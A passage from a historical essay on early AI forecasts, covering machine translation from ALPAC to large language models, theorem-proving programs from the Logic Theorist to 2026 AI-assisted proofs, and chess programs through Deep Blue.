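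The committee found no shortage of translators. One government translation service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. About 500 translators were looking for work through the federal employment office in Washington, which had no requests for full-time translators. The committee was puzzled by the idea of spending large sums to mechanize "a small and already economically depressed industry" with fewer than 5,000 workers.

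The machines' output was hard to read. In one test using English translations of Russian physics documents, readers were 21% slower with raw machine output than with a human translation, and they understood 29% less. After an editor had corrected the output, they were still 11% slower and understood 13% less. Another system translated the word for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". ALPAC reprinted some of the 1954 sentences beside passages from four systems of the mid-1960s and observed that the older translations were more readable.

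Machine translation was not cheap. The Air Force's system, including its human editors, cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, against $40 for government staff translators and $33 for outside contractors. A translation service with 4,000 contractors charged $16 per 1,000 English words for work that experts judged better. The Air Force took 109 days on average to deliver a document. Leaving out the editors would have saved money only by shifting their work to the readers, and ALPAC calculated that human translation was cheaper than unedited machine output once more than 20 people wanted to read a document.

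ALPAC concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect", but it did not say there never would be. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led the research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, though he thought it "anybody's guess" when. The committee preferred tools for human translators. In a German experiment with four translators, those without a computer-made glossary of their text's technical terms took 66% longer on average than those with one.

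Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, says that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years and persuaded the public that the field was hopeless. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, found that only a few American institutions had projects. The report did not cause all of this decline, since the projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962, Harvard's ended in 1964, and Georgetown had received no funding after 1963. ALPAC also recommended that the government spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on the study of language with computers, but readers of its verdict on translation tended to forget this.

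Hutchins complains that ALPAC judged the field too narrowly. It considered only what the American government and armed forces needed, mostly help with Russian documents, and ignored business and every other language. Two of its four sample systems were unfinished prototypes, and it was unfair to compare any of the four with the 1954 sentences. It also used its evidence on editing selectively. Of 22 translators who tried correcting machine output, eight found it harder than translating, six about the same and eight easier, but ALPAC quoted at length a physicist who had found editing at least as slow as translating.

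The complaint is fair, but it weakens the committee's advice on funding more than its judgment of translation quality. A committee that had considered Canada's need for French or Europe's need for a dozen language pairs might well have found reasons to keep funding the work, but the translations would still have contained errors like "maritime piglets." Programs of that period needed human editors except in very restricted fields, such as weather reports.

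### Learning to translate from examples

In the late 1980s researchers at IBM tried again with hardly any rules of grammar. They had a computer estimate two kinds of probability from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. P(*e*) was how likely a string of words *e* was to be an English sentence, and P(*f* | *e*) was how likely the French sentence *f* was as a translation of *e*. To translate *f*, the program searched for the *e* with the highest value of P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*). Bar-Hillel had warned against this, writing that a machine should never make decisions "on purely frequential reasons".

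Statistical systems of this type became widespread in the 2000s. Neural networks began to replace them around 2016, when Google switched its translation service to a neural system. Neural systems also learn from translated text, but they convert the whole sentence into numbers and then generate the translation one piece at a time, so distant words can affect each choice. Large language models have since taken the lead. They learn mostly from ordinary text, and translation is only one of many things they can do.

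These models translate the passage about Little John correctly. The sentence is so famous that it was probably in their training data, but they also handle less familiar cases. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Here "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. A translator into French has to know which is meant, because the French word for "trophy" is masculine and the word for "suitcase" is feminine. By 2019 the best language models were getting about 90% of these sentences right.

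Bar-Hillel was therefore right that good translation needs knowledge of the world, and the systems that lacked it stayed poor for decades. He wrongly thought this obstacle was permanent because he assumed that somebody would have to write the encyclopedia. A model that learns to predict enormous amounts of text picks up much of what the encyclopedia would have contained, including roughly which things fit inside which others. Weaver's idea about context was also better than Bar-Hillel allowed, although it needed far more text than the book being translated. The 1960 remark about learning machines has proved much more accurate than the "never" of 1962.

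The machine Dostert forecast arrived about sixty years late, and its method took almost nothing from his. Twenty more years of rule-writing did not produce a general translator, so his forecast would still have been wrong if he had set the date at 1980.

### Quality in 2025 and 2026

The annual Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT, compares many systems on the same texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports an evaluation of 60 systems on deliberately difficult texts. People judged the output for half of the 30 language pairs. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 had the most wins. Specialised engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below the large language models on every task. This result is relevant to transfer because the systems built only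 to translate lost to systems that also write code and answer questions about chemistry.

Translation tests keep having to get harder as systems improve. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a Cohere translation model, calls an earlier WMT test set mostly "solved" by the best systems and the 2026 set significantly more difficult. Researchers now also get better results by running models for longer on each translation. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), Wu, Troshin and colleagues had language models revise their drafts repeatedly to produce a pool of candidates. Other models then compared the candidates in pairs and voted for the best.

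Older automatic scores for translation no longer agree well with human judgments, so Cohere's developers asked GPT-5.6 Sol to grade the translations. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) also uses an AI judge, which placed strong general-purpose models such as GPT 5.5 near the top across 21 language pairs. The paper raises the possibility that such a judge favours translations that stay close to the structure of the original and penalises the freer choices of a person translating from scratch. If so, this bias may partly explain any score above a human translator's.

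Large language models still have weaknesses as translators. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) examines their failures in languages with little training text. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026), on scientific texts in English and Turkish, reports that models are still well behind human experts at following expert terminology, although Dostert had expected technical vocabulary to be the easy part. Bar-Hillel's objection to smooth translations that are occasionally wrong applies more strongly to a system whose English is nearly always smooth.

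### Translators' work

Nobody at the 1954 demonstration made a prominent labour forecast, but a prediction that machines would replace translators would have looked wrong for a long time. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 51,000 jobs for interpreters and translators in 2008 and about 76,000 in 2018, while free online translation became common. Growth then stopped, and the count was about 75,000 in 2024. These figures include interpreters, who work with speech and often have to be in the room, so they may obscure a fall in the number of people who translate documents.

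Employment can also grow by less than it would have without machine translation. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared local labour markets in the United States and found that translators' employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that the country would otherwise have gained about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023.

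Pay is harder to track. American interpreters and translators earned a median of $59,440 a year in May 2024, but that figure excludes the self-employed, who are numerous in this occupation and have the least protection when rates fall. When the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, surveyed its members in January 2024, 36% of the translators said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. People who had lost work may have been more likely to reply, so the true shares could be lower. But the survey took place before large language models became so much better than the specialised engines, so the shares may have risen since.

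As Bar-Hillel recommended, many translators now correct machine drafts. They are usually paid less per word for this than for their own translations. ALPAC had already found in its own small trial that correcting took as long as translating, but that people were willing to do it for less.

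## Theorem proving and the predictions of Simon and Newell, 1956 to 1973

A proof in formal logic requires only a few axioms, some rules for deriving one statement from another, and the theorem itself. It needs none of the knowledge about toy boxes and playpens that the translation programs lacked. Finding the proof can still be hard, and people who are good at it are considered clever. So when Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw wrote a program that found proofs, they had better reason than the makers of ENIAC to think that a machine was reasoning.

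In June 1956, Newell and Simon described a program they called the Logic Theorist in *The Logic Theory Machine*, a report for the RAND Corporation. Most programs of the time followed a procedure that was certain to produce the answer, but this one used rules of thumb like those people use to solve problems. Simon first tried it without a computer by having his family and some students act out its parts from instruction cards. Shaw later got it running on RAND's machine in Santa Monica, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*.

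### Working backwards from the theorem

The theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The early ones concern only statements built with words such as "not", "or" and "implies". The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove, using three methods.

The simplest method was substitution. The program looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem that it could turn into the goal by replacing letters with other expressions. One axiom is "if A or A, then A". Replacing A with "not-p" gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so the program could rewrite the first half as "p implies not-p". The result, "if p implies not-p, then not-p", is one of the theorems on its list.

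If substitution failed, the program tried detachment. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and took A as its new goal. If the goal was an implication, the program could also try chaining. To prove "A implies C", it looked for a known theorem "A implies B" and then tried to prove "B implies C", or it found a known "B implies C" and tried to prove "A implies B". It could apply all three methods to each new goal, and it had a proof as soon as substitution worked on one of these goals. The program used rules of thumb to shorten the search, mostly by skipping known theorems that did not look enough like the goal.

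Newell, Shaw and Simon published the results in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957). The program failed in 14 of 52 attempts, mostly because it ran out of time or memory. It took 12 minutes to prove that if "P or Q" is false then P is false, and it gave up on another theorem after 23 minutes. But for one theorem it found a better proof than the one in the book. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected a paper that Newell and Simon submitted with the Logic Theorist as a co-author, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*.

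### A faster program that did not imitate people

In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote three theorem-proving programs at an IBM laboratory. He had no interest in how people find proofs. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960) describes a method that proves theorems of this simple kind without guessing.

Wang's first program wrote a theorem's assumptions to the left of an arrow and its conclusion to the right, then removed the logical words one at a time. For the theorem that took the Logic Theorist 12 minutes, it started with "not (P or Q)" on the left and "not P" on the right. A statement beginning with "not" can move to the other side of the arrow if it loses the "not". Two such moves put P on the left and "P or Q" on the right, and a third step split "P or Q" into P and Q. P was now on both sides, which proved the theorem. Every step removes a logical word, so the procedure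 always ends. If it ends without a match, it has found a case in which the statement being tested is false.

This took about three seconds. Wang's program proved all 52 of the Logic Theorist's theorems in less than five minutes, most of it spent reading cards and printing, and more than 200 theorems in about 37 minutes. Wang's computer was faster than RAND's, but much less than 240 times faster.

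Newell, Shaw and Simon had defended their rules of thumb by pointing out that an automatic procedure might need thousands of years to prove the same theorem. Wang replied that they had chosen a particularly inefficient procedure for the comparison. He wrote that there was no need to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife, and that they had failed to kill it anyway.

Wang admitted that the comparison could look unfair, and it was unfair if the aim was to learn how people find proofs, because people do not use his method. But Simon went on to predict what machines would achieve, and Wang's result was very relevant to those predictions. It showed that proving these 52 theorems did not require anything like human ingenuity, so a program's success with them was poor evidence that it had any.

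Wang's method was also limited, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can settle every statement once logic includes the words "all" and "some". Wang found that the theorems of this type in *Principia* happened to belong to an easy class, and his third program proved about 85% of more than 150 of them in an hour. Most of mathematics falls outside that class, and there a program has to search for a proof.

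### Ten billion sequences

If a program can make ten different inferences at each step of a proof, there are 100 possible sequences of two steps, 1,000 of three and ten billion of ten. Wang's second program, which made up statements and tested them, tested about 14,000 an hour. At that rate, testing ten billion sequences would take more than 80 years. A computer a thousand times faster would need only a month, but a proof three steps longer would take it 80 years again. This multiplication of possibilities as a problem grows is called the combinatorial explosion, and it makes exhaustive search impossible.

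Rules of thumb help a great deal with short proofs. If they cut the ten inferences at each step to the two most promising, only 1,024 ten-step sequences remain, but there are still about a billion thirty-step sequences. The rules may also discard the right inference. If they keep it nine times out of ten at each step, they will preserve a given ten-step proof about 35% of the time and a thirty-step proof about 4% of the time. A program can therefore do very well on short proofs and almost never find a long one using the same rules.

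Herbert Gelernter's geometry program at IBM used an unusually good rule of thumb, which was to check each proposed intermediate goal against a diagram and discard any that were false in it. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), Licklider reported that the program worked at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students and made similar errors. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. This did not happen, and number theory offered no equally good substitute for the diagram.

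Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, used this as his clearest example of early success followed by unexpected difficulty. He also examined a claim by the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby that Gelernter's program had found a proof that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed. The theorem, which is near the beginning of Euclid, was that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. The proof compares the triangle with its mirror image, and Pappus of Alexandria had published it around AD 300.

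### Four predictions for 1967

Simon made his predictions at the 1957 banquet, when the Logic Theorist was about a year old. Within ten years, he said, a computer would be the world chess champion, would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that within the same period most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

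Only the second of these forecasts was about the skill the Logic Theorist had already shown. The fourth depended on what psychologists chose to do rather than on a machine's skill.

The mathematician Richard Bellman, who also worked at RAND, objected in *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958). He jokingly advised anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet to "Never make negative predictions." One machine can refute a prediction that something will never happen, whereas someone who predicts that it will happen can always ask for more time. That was a fair comment on Simon's "visible future" but not on the four predictions, which had a deadline. Bellman's more serious complaint was that it was irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without explaining what those words mean when applied to machines.

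In *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell answered in turn the charges that they were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. They wrote that they had given no special explanation of the words because they were using them in exactly the sense the words have for human behaviour. This is clear, but it makes the claim much harder to defend, because a person who can find proofs in logic has learned to do so and can usually learn to do something else. The Logic Theorist could store and reuse the theorems it had proved, which is learning in a sense, but it could not have learned to play cards.

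By November 1967 the theorem prediction had failed. The closest thing to a success was a result in lattice theory, a branch of algebra, from a program called SAM in the mid-1960s. It settled an open question, but mathematicians had steered the program, and hardly anyone outside the specialty would have called the result important. Wang's second program had kept about 1,000 statements as worthwhile theorems in an hour, but Wang was disappointed that too many of them were trivial. A machine could easily produce new theorems, but nobody knew how to specify what makes a theorem important.

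The music prediction is harder to score, because Simon did not say which critics or how many. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and a "competent judge" had told him that the result was aesthetically interesting. In 1962 the composer Iannis Xenakis used an IBM computer to calculate the notes of several pieces that critics took seriously. But Xenakis had designed the rules and edited the output, so the critics were mostly admiring his work. The prediction failed on any ordinary reading, though a generous reader could say it had come true by the 1990s, when the composer David Cope's program wrote pieces in the style of Bach that some audiences mistook for his.

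Psychologists were much slower to adopt computer programs as theories than Simon expected. Gigerenzer and Goldstein looked at the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder George Miller shared many of Simon's ideas. The center had its own computer, but as late as 1969 it was running no simulations of thinking. In 1965–66 the computer was used for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Even at Simon's university, most of the younger psychologists resisted, although funding was available from about 1961.

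Attitudes changed when small computers reached psychology laboratories in the late 1970s. Many psychologists have since described memory and attention in terms borrowed from computing, so the second half of Simon's sentence, about qualitative statements, fits much later cognitive psychology. It never fitted most of psychology, which also includes the study of personality, social behaviour and mental illness.

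### From proofs to problems in general

Simon and Newell expected heuristic search, rather than the Logic Theorist itself, to carry over to other problems. If those problems differ from logic only in their content, a program that keeps its method separate from the content should solve any of them once someone supplies the content. Logic was a natural place to start because philosophers had treated it for centuries as the purest form of reasoning.

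Newell and Simon built the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in the late 1950s. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference between them, and looked in a table for an action that reduces that type of difference. If something prevented the action, removing the obstacle became a new goal. Their example was a parent who wants to get a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car reduces distance. But the car won't start because it needs a battery, so the parent's next problem is how to reach a repair shop.

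GPS solved the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. It was a real achievement for one program to solve both this puzzle and logic problems. But the puzzle has at most 32 possible arrangements, including which bank the boat is on, so it hardly tests whether a method can handle a combinatorial explosion.

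A person also had to write the table of differences and actions for each new type of problem. This was easy for a puzzle about six people crossing a river, but nobody could list the possible drafts of the sick-leave policy that Simon had mentioned in his talk, or the differences between a bad policy and a good one. The program was general in that its search method stayed the same, but most of the work was in writing these tables. By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had applied GPS to eleven kinds of problem, nearly all of them puzzles or formal exercises.

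In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would provide the problem-solving power their predictions required. By December 1962 Newell was more cautious. In a paper that Dreyfus praised for its rare candour, he reviewed the difficulties of organising the chess program, the Logic Theorist and GPS, and said that most of these problems remained at least partly unsolved.

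### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's best-known sentence comes from a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations. He wrote that "technologically" machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do." He then discussed what people would do "economically," relying on comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do what he or she is *relatively* best at.

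Suppose a machine does payroll a thousand times as fast as a person and drives an excavator twice as fast. In each hour it spends digging, it could have done payroll work that would take a person a thousand hours, so the company does best to use the machine for payroll and hire a driver. Simon expected people to keep their greatest relative advantage in jobs like the driver's, including manual work on rough ground, some kinds of problem solving that nobody could reduce to routine, and face-to-face services.

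Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, thinks these predictions about jobs hold up remarkably well, which is hard to dispute for the period Simon had in mind. American workers in 1985 were doing much of what he had said they would be doing. His technological prediction was badly wrong. In 1980 no machine could do the work of a competent secretary, let alone all the work a man could do. Simon was right about jobs partly because machines could not do most of them, a reason he had not given.

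The argument from comparative advantage also depends on machines being scarce enough that an hour of their time is worth saving. It shows which jobs people would keep, but not that those jobs would pay a living wage. In a letter to *The New York Review of Books* answering the economist Robert Heilbroner, Simon (1966) called automation a "bogeyman" and said people would do better to worry about population, poverty and the bomb. He asked whether he and Heilbroner would have any trouble spending $14,000 a year, the average he expected for 1986.

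Marvin Minsky's forecasts were also about skills rather than jobs. In 1961 he wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". By 1967 he had dropped the "may" and was convinced that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved", as Muehlhauser quotes him.

Minsky also relied on evidence other than proofs. His students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had written programs for several kinds of problem, including one that solved calculus problems and another that solved algebra problems stated in English. Each program was written separately and could do only its own task, though together they looked like evidence of growing generality. A field can produce many narrow programs, one per doctoral thesis, without getting closer to a single machine that can do more than one task.

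If a generation is about 30 years, Minsky's forecast period ended in the late 1990s. By then, computers could beat the world chess champion but could not reliably understand a paragraph of ordinary English.

### Lighthill's report and the replies

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI funding. Its chairman asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and called the result a "highly personal view". The council published it with four responses as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

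Lighthill divided the field into three parts. Category A was advanced automation, meaning machines that replace people for a definite purpose, such as reading print or proving theorems. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and human psychology. He thought both had made respectable progress but had often fallen short of expectations. Category B, which he called "building robots", was supposed to connect the other two, and he found it the most disappointing. He used "robot" to mean any device that imitates a human ability without doing anything useful, which would include a program that solved puzzles.

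He attributed the disappointments mainly to the combinatorial explosion. Programs that worked on small problems failed on large ones because the number of possibilities grew much faster than the size of the problem. He argued that successful programs worked because people had put in detailed knowledge of one narrow subject, so one program's success gave little reason to expect the next to succeed.

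John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", answered Lighthill in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* (McCarthy, 1974). He said that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main purpose, which was to study problem solving regardless of whether an animal or a machine does it. He gave the example of chess, which seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". He also objected that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic, in the usual sense, was a device for reducing it.

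That is true, but it does not really answer Lighthill. Researchers knew about the explosion and expected their heuristics to contain it, but they were wrong for most large problems. McCarthy nearly conceded this when he wrote that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving. He also explained how the predictions with target dates came about. Now and then, he said, a researcher invents a general scheme that ought to handle any problem once somebody supplies the knowledge. GPS was his first example. In his account, the belief that all problem solving would fit the scheme led to published predictions, and the goals might have been met if the inventors had been right about the scheme.

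McCarthy wrote that one such scheme would most likely prove adequate eventually, but he asked inventors to express their hopes "in a more guarded form". He judged that AI research had so far been "only moderately successful".

The responses printed with the report gave AI mixed support. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, defended it as a subject in its own right with real contributions to psychology. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh also thought that its chief value lay in what it could show about human thought, and he suggested the name "cognitive science" for that work. Lighthill's view prevailed, and the report caused British academics and their funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

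### Important theorems, from 1976 to 2026

Computers first helped to prove a famous theorem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and had a computer check them. Like ENIAC, the computer carried out a large calculation that people had planned, so the proof does not fulfil Simon's prediction.

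A better candidate came in October 1996, when EQP, a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, proved that three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Herbert Robbins had posed the problem in the 1930s, and good mathematicians had failed to solve it. EQP found the proof in about eight days without human help. If the Robbins problem counts as important, Simon's prediction came true 29 years late.

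No such doubt applies to the results of 2026. In early November, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a central problem about the power of quantum computers, on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Human experts have since worked through and understood the proof, according to Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026). On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)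 quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, confirmed it with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

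A strict reader could still object that the machine proved an important theorem but didn't discover it, because Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. Few people would now defend Simon's critics that way.

The delay came from how programs chose each step as well as from slow computers. With ten choices at each step, a machine a million times faster can search only six steps further, far too few to get from *Principia* to the Riemann hypothesis. Newell and Simon wrote their rules of thumb for choosing steps by hand. Current models acquire something similar but far richer by training on enormous amounts of text and on their own successful attempts at problems. This training required faster computers, but nobody in 1957 was proposing it as a way to prove theorems.

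Simon and Newell were therefore right that finding hard proofs would depend on good judgment about what to try, and Wang's fast procedure for easy theorems did not remove that need. But Wang had also predicted that machines would one day check new mathematics much as programmers debug a program, which describes Lean well. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis combined a model that had learned what to try with a program that checked every step, two approaches that had looked like rivals in 1960.

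The broader inference that a machine able to prove important theorems would soon be able to do the rest of people's mental work was less accurate than the theorem prediction. This did not happen in 1996, because EQP could only search for proofs from equations. General-purpose models later acquired the easier-looking skills first, and Claude could draft a passable sick-leave policy years before it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

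## Chess and Go, 1950 to 2017

Chess, like formal logic, has a few exact rules that anyone can learn in an afternoon, but knowing them is not enough to play well. People have long seen skill at chess as a sign of a powerful mind. The first of Simon's four predictions for 1967 was that a computer would be chess champion. Many early AI researchers thought that a machine that could win at chess would have most of what it needed for other mental work.

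### A wedge for other problems

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, explained how a computer might play a decent game of chess and admitted that the problem was perhaps of no practical importance. He hoped solving it would act as a "wedge" for similar but more significant problems. He listed eight kinds of machine he thought possible "in the immediate future", including machines to design electrical filters, route telephone calls, translate between languages, orchestrate a melody and make logical deductions.

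Shannon wanted to start with chess because its rules and goal were sharply defined and it was neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. Most people also believed that playing it well required thinking. He wrote that if a machine played well, they would have to either admit that a machine might think or narrow their idea of thinking, but he did not say which he would choose.

The forecasts on his list were about other skills, and they were fairly accurate. By 1957 a computer was designing small electric motors for a manufacturer, as Simon mentioned in the talk that Conversable Economist reprints. The Logic Theorist was proving theorems by then too. Translation took about sixty years. Work on chess contributed little to most of these advances, although Newell had been planning a chess program before he and Simon turned to logic.

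Newell, Shaw and Simon expected more from chess than Shannon did. In 1958 they wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, Simon's former student Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck wrote that the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. These scientists thought they could find the principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other tasks. Feigenbaum and McCorduck added that somebody should have noticed that many brilliant chess players were otherwise unexceptional and that many brilliant people played mediocre chess.

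### How a program chooses a move

Shannon estimated that a player usually has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side can be played in about 1,000 ways. A game of 40 moves by each side can be played in about 10^120 ways. A machine that checked a million of these games a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A program therefore has to look only a few moves ahead and judge the positions it reaches.

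Shannon's example of a scoring function for chess positions gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It took off half a point for each badly placed pawn and added a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The king was worth 200, so that losing it outweighed everything else. The score was White's total minus Black's.

The program then works backwards, assuming that White always chooses the move leading to the highest score and Black the move leading to the lowest. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves, and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the first move.

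A program can reach the same decision with less work. Suppose it has found that the first move guarantees White +1, and the first reply it examines to the second move leads to −7. It can skip the other two replies, because Black can already hold White to −7, which is worse for White than +1. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the score of the move the program chooses.

*A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives the average number of legal moves in a chess position as about 35. Looking ahead four moves by each side then means scoring 35^8 positions, or about 2.25 trillion. If the program always examines the best move first, alpha-beta pruning reduces this to 35^4 + 35^4 − 1, or about 3 million. At a million positions a second, this shortens the search from 26 days to three seconds. Programs do not know the best move in advance, but they achieve much of this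 reduction by trying likely moves first, such as captures.

Human players also prune this way. John McCarthy remarked that Turing and Shannon both overlooked this kind of pruning when they designed chess programs. "We humans are not very good at identifying the heuristics we ourselves use," he wrote, in a passage on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page.

Pruning lets a program look about twice as far ahead for the same effort, but the number of positions still grows exponentially with depth. Programs that stopped at a fixed depth also missed losses that they could delay beyond it. Marsland describes a position in which a program about to lose its queen can give away four pawns, one after another, to delay the capture. The loss of the queen is then too far ahead for the program to find, so it scores the position as if the queen were safe.

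These chess techniques were not much use for translating a letter. Alpha-beta pruning, for example, needs two opponents with opposite goals, a complete list of the legal moves, and a numerical estimate of who is ahead.

### Levy's bet

Simon and Newell predicted a computer champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Hans Berliner, a strong chess player who later became a computer scientist, had read about the program on which they based this prediction, and he laughed. It had never played in a tournament, and by his account it showed serious weaknesses even against supposed champions. Simon later told him that such predictions were important because they galvanised a field towards a goal. Even if that is true, it only justifies setting a target, not expecting to reach it. In 1967 the best program, written by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology,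 played like an ordinary amateur.

The next forecast was more modest. In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat McCarthy in a friendly game at a conference party in Edinburgh. McCarthy said that a program would beat Levy within ten years. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) recounts that Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong. Their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of the bet. Others joined later, and the total reached £1,250.

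In 1973 Levy wrote that he would clearly win the bet, and would still win if it ran for another ten years. He had seen so little conceptual progress that he was tempted to speculate that no program would reach the standard of an International Master, the title below grandmaster, before 2000. In the same passage, quoted on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap, he wrote that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book".

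Levy won the bet in Toronto in 1978, beating a program called Chess 4.7 by 3½ to 1½, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The program won one game. In 1989 he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, a machine from Carnegie Mellon University. McCarthy's forecast about chess itself was thus about eleven years early, and Levy had been right, by a year, that he could safely extend the bet by ten years. His longer-range forecasts were much worse. Deep Thought had beaten a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, and the electronic world champion arrived 24 years after he had said the idea belonged in science fiction.

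Other experts shared Levy's pessimism. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts at a 1984 computing conference could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player.

### Hofstadter's speculation

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that some programs might be able to beat anyone at chess, but that they would be "programs of general intelligence" and as temperamental as people. Invited to play, such a program might reply, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." He gave no date, but a single program that could beat anyone at chess without having general intelligence would refute the claim.

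In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, returned to the passage after Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. Davis thought that events had already disproved the prediction. Deep Blue could beat almost anyone at chess, but it could not talk about poetry or even about chess. It could not answer "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop now on a black square would ever stand on a white one.

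Davis also agreed with Hofstadter on a deeper point, that a program that could not step back from the game would be far less adaptable than a person, however well it played. Kasparov had won by stepping back, working out where the machine was weak and steering it there.

Kasparov tried the same approach in the second game of the 1997 rematch. Computers had always played badly in closed positions, where the pieces have little contact and there is not much to calculate, so he steered the game into one. He lost, a possibility Davis had allowed for. The loss does not refute Davis's point about adaptability, but a computer evidently did not need adaptability to win at chess.

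### Deep Blue

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the machine that won the rematch by 3½ to 2½. It had 30 ordinary processors and 480 special chips that could only search and score chess positions. In its longer searches during the match, it examined an average of 126 million positions a second, and 330 million at its fastest. The often-quoted 200 million is its usual speed in quiet positions. In three minutes it could examine every sequence of about six moves by each side, and it followed the most forcing sequences much further.

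Deep Blue's success depended on a great deal of human knowledge about chess as well as on speed. Its scoring function used about 8,000 features of a position, such as trapped pieces and the safety of the king. The team spent most of the time between the two matches improving this function, partly in response to weaknesses that Kasparov and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had exposed. Because the engineers had built the features into the chips, they could change a feature's weight but could not add a new feature without making new chips.

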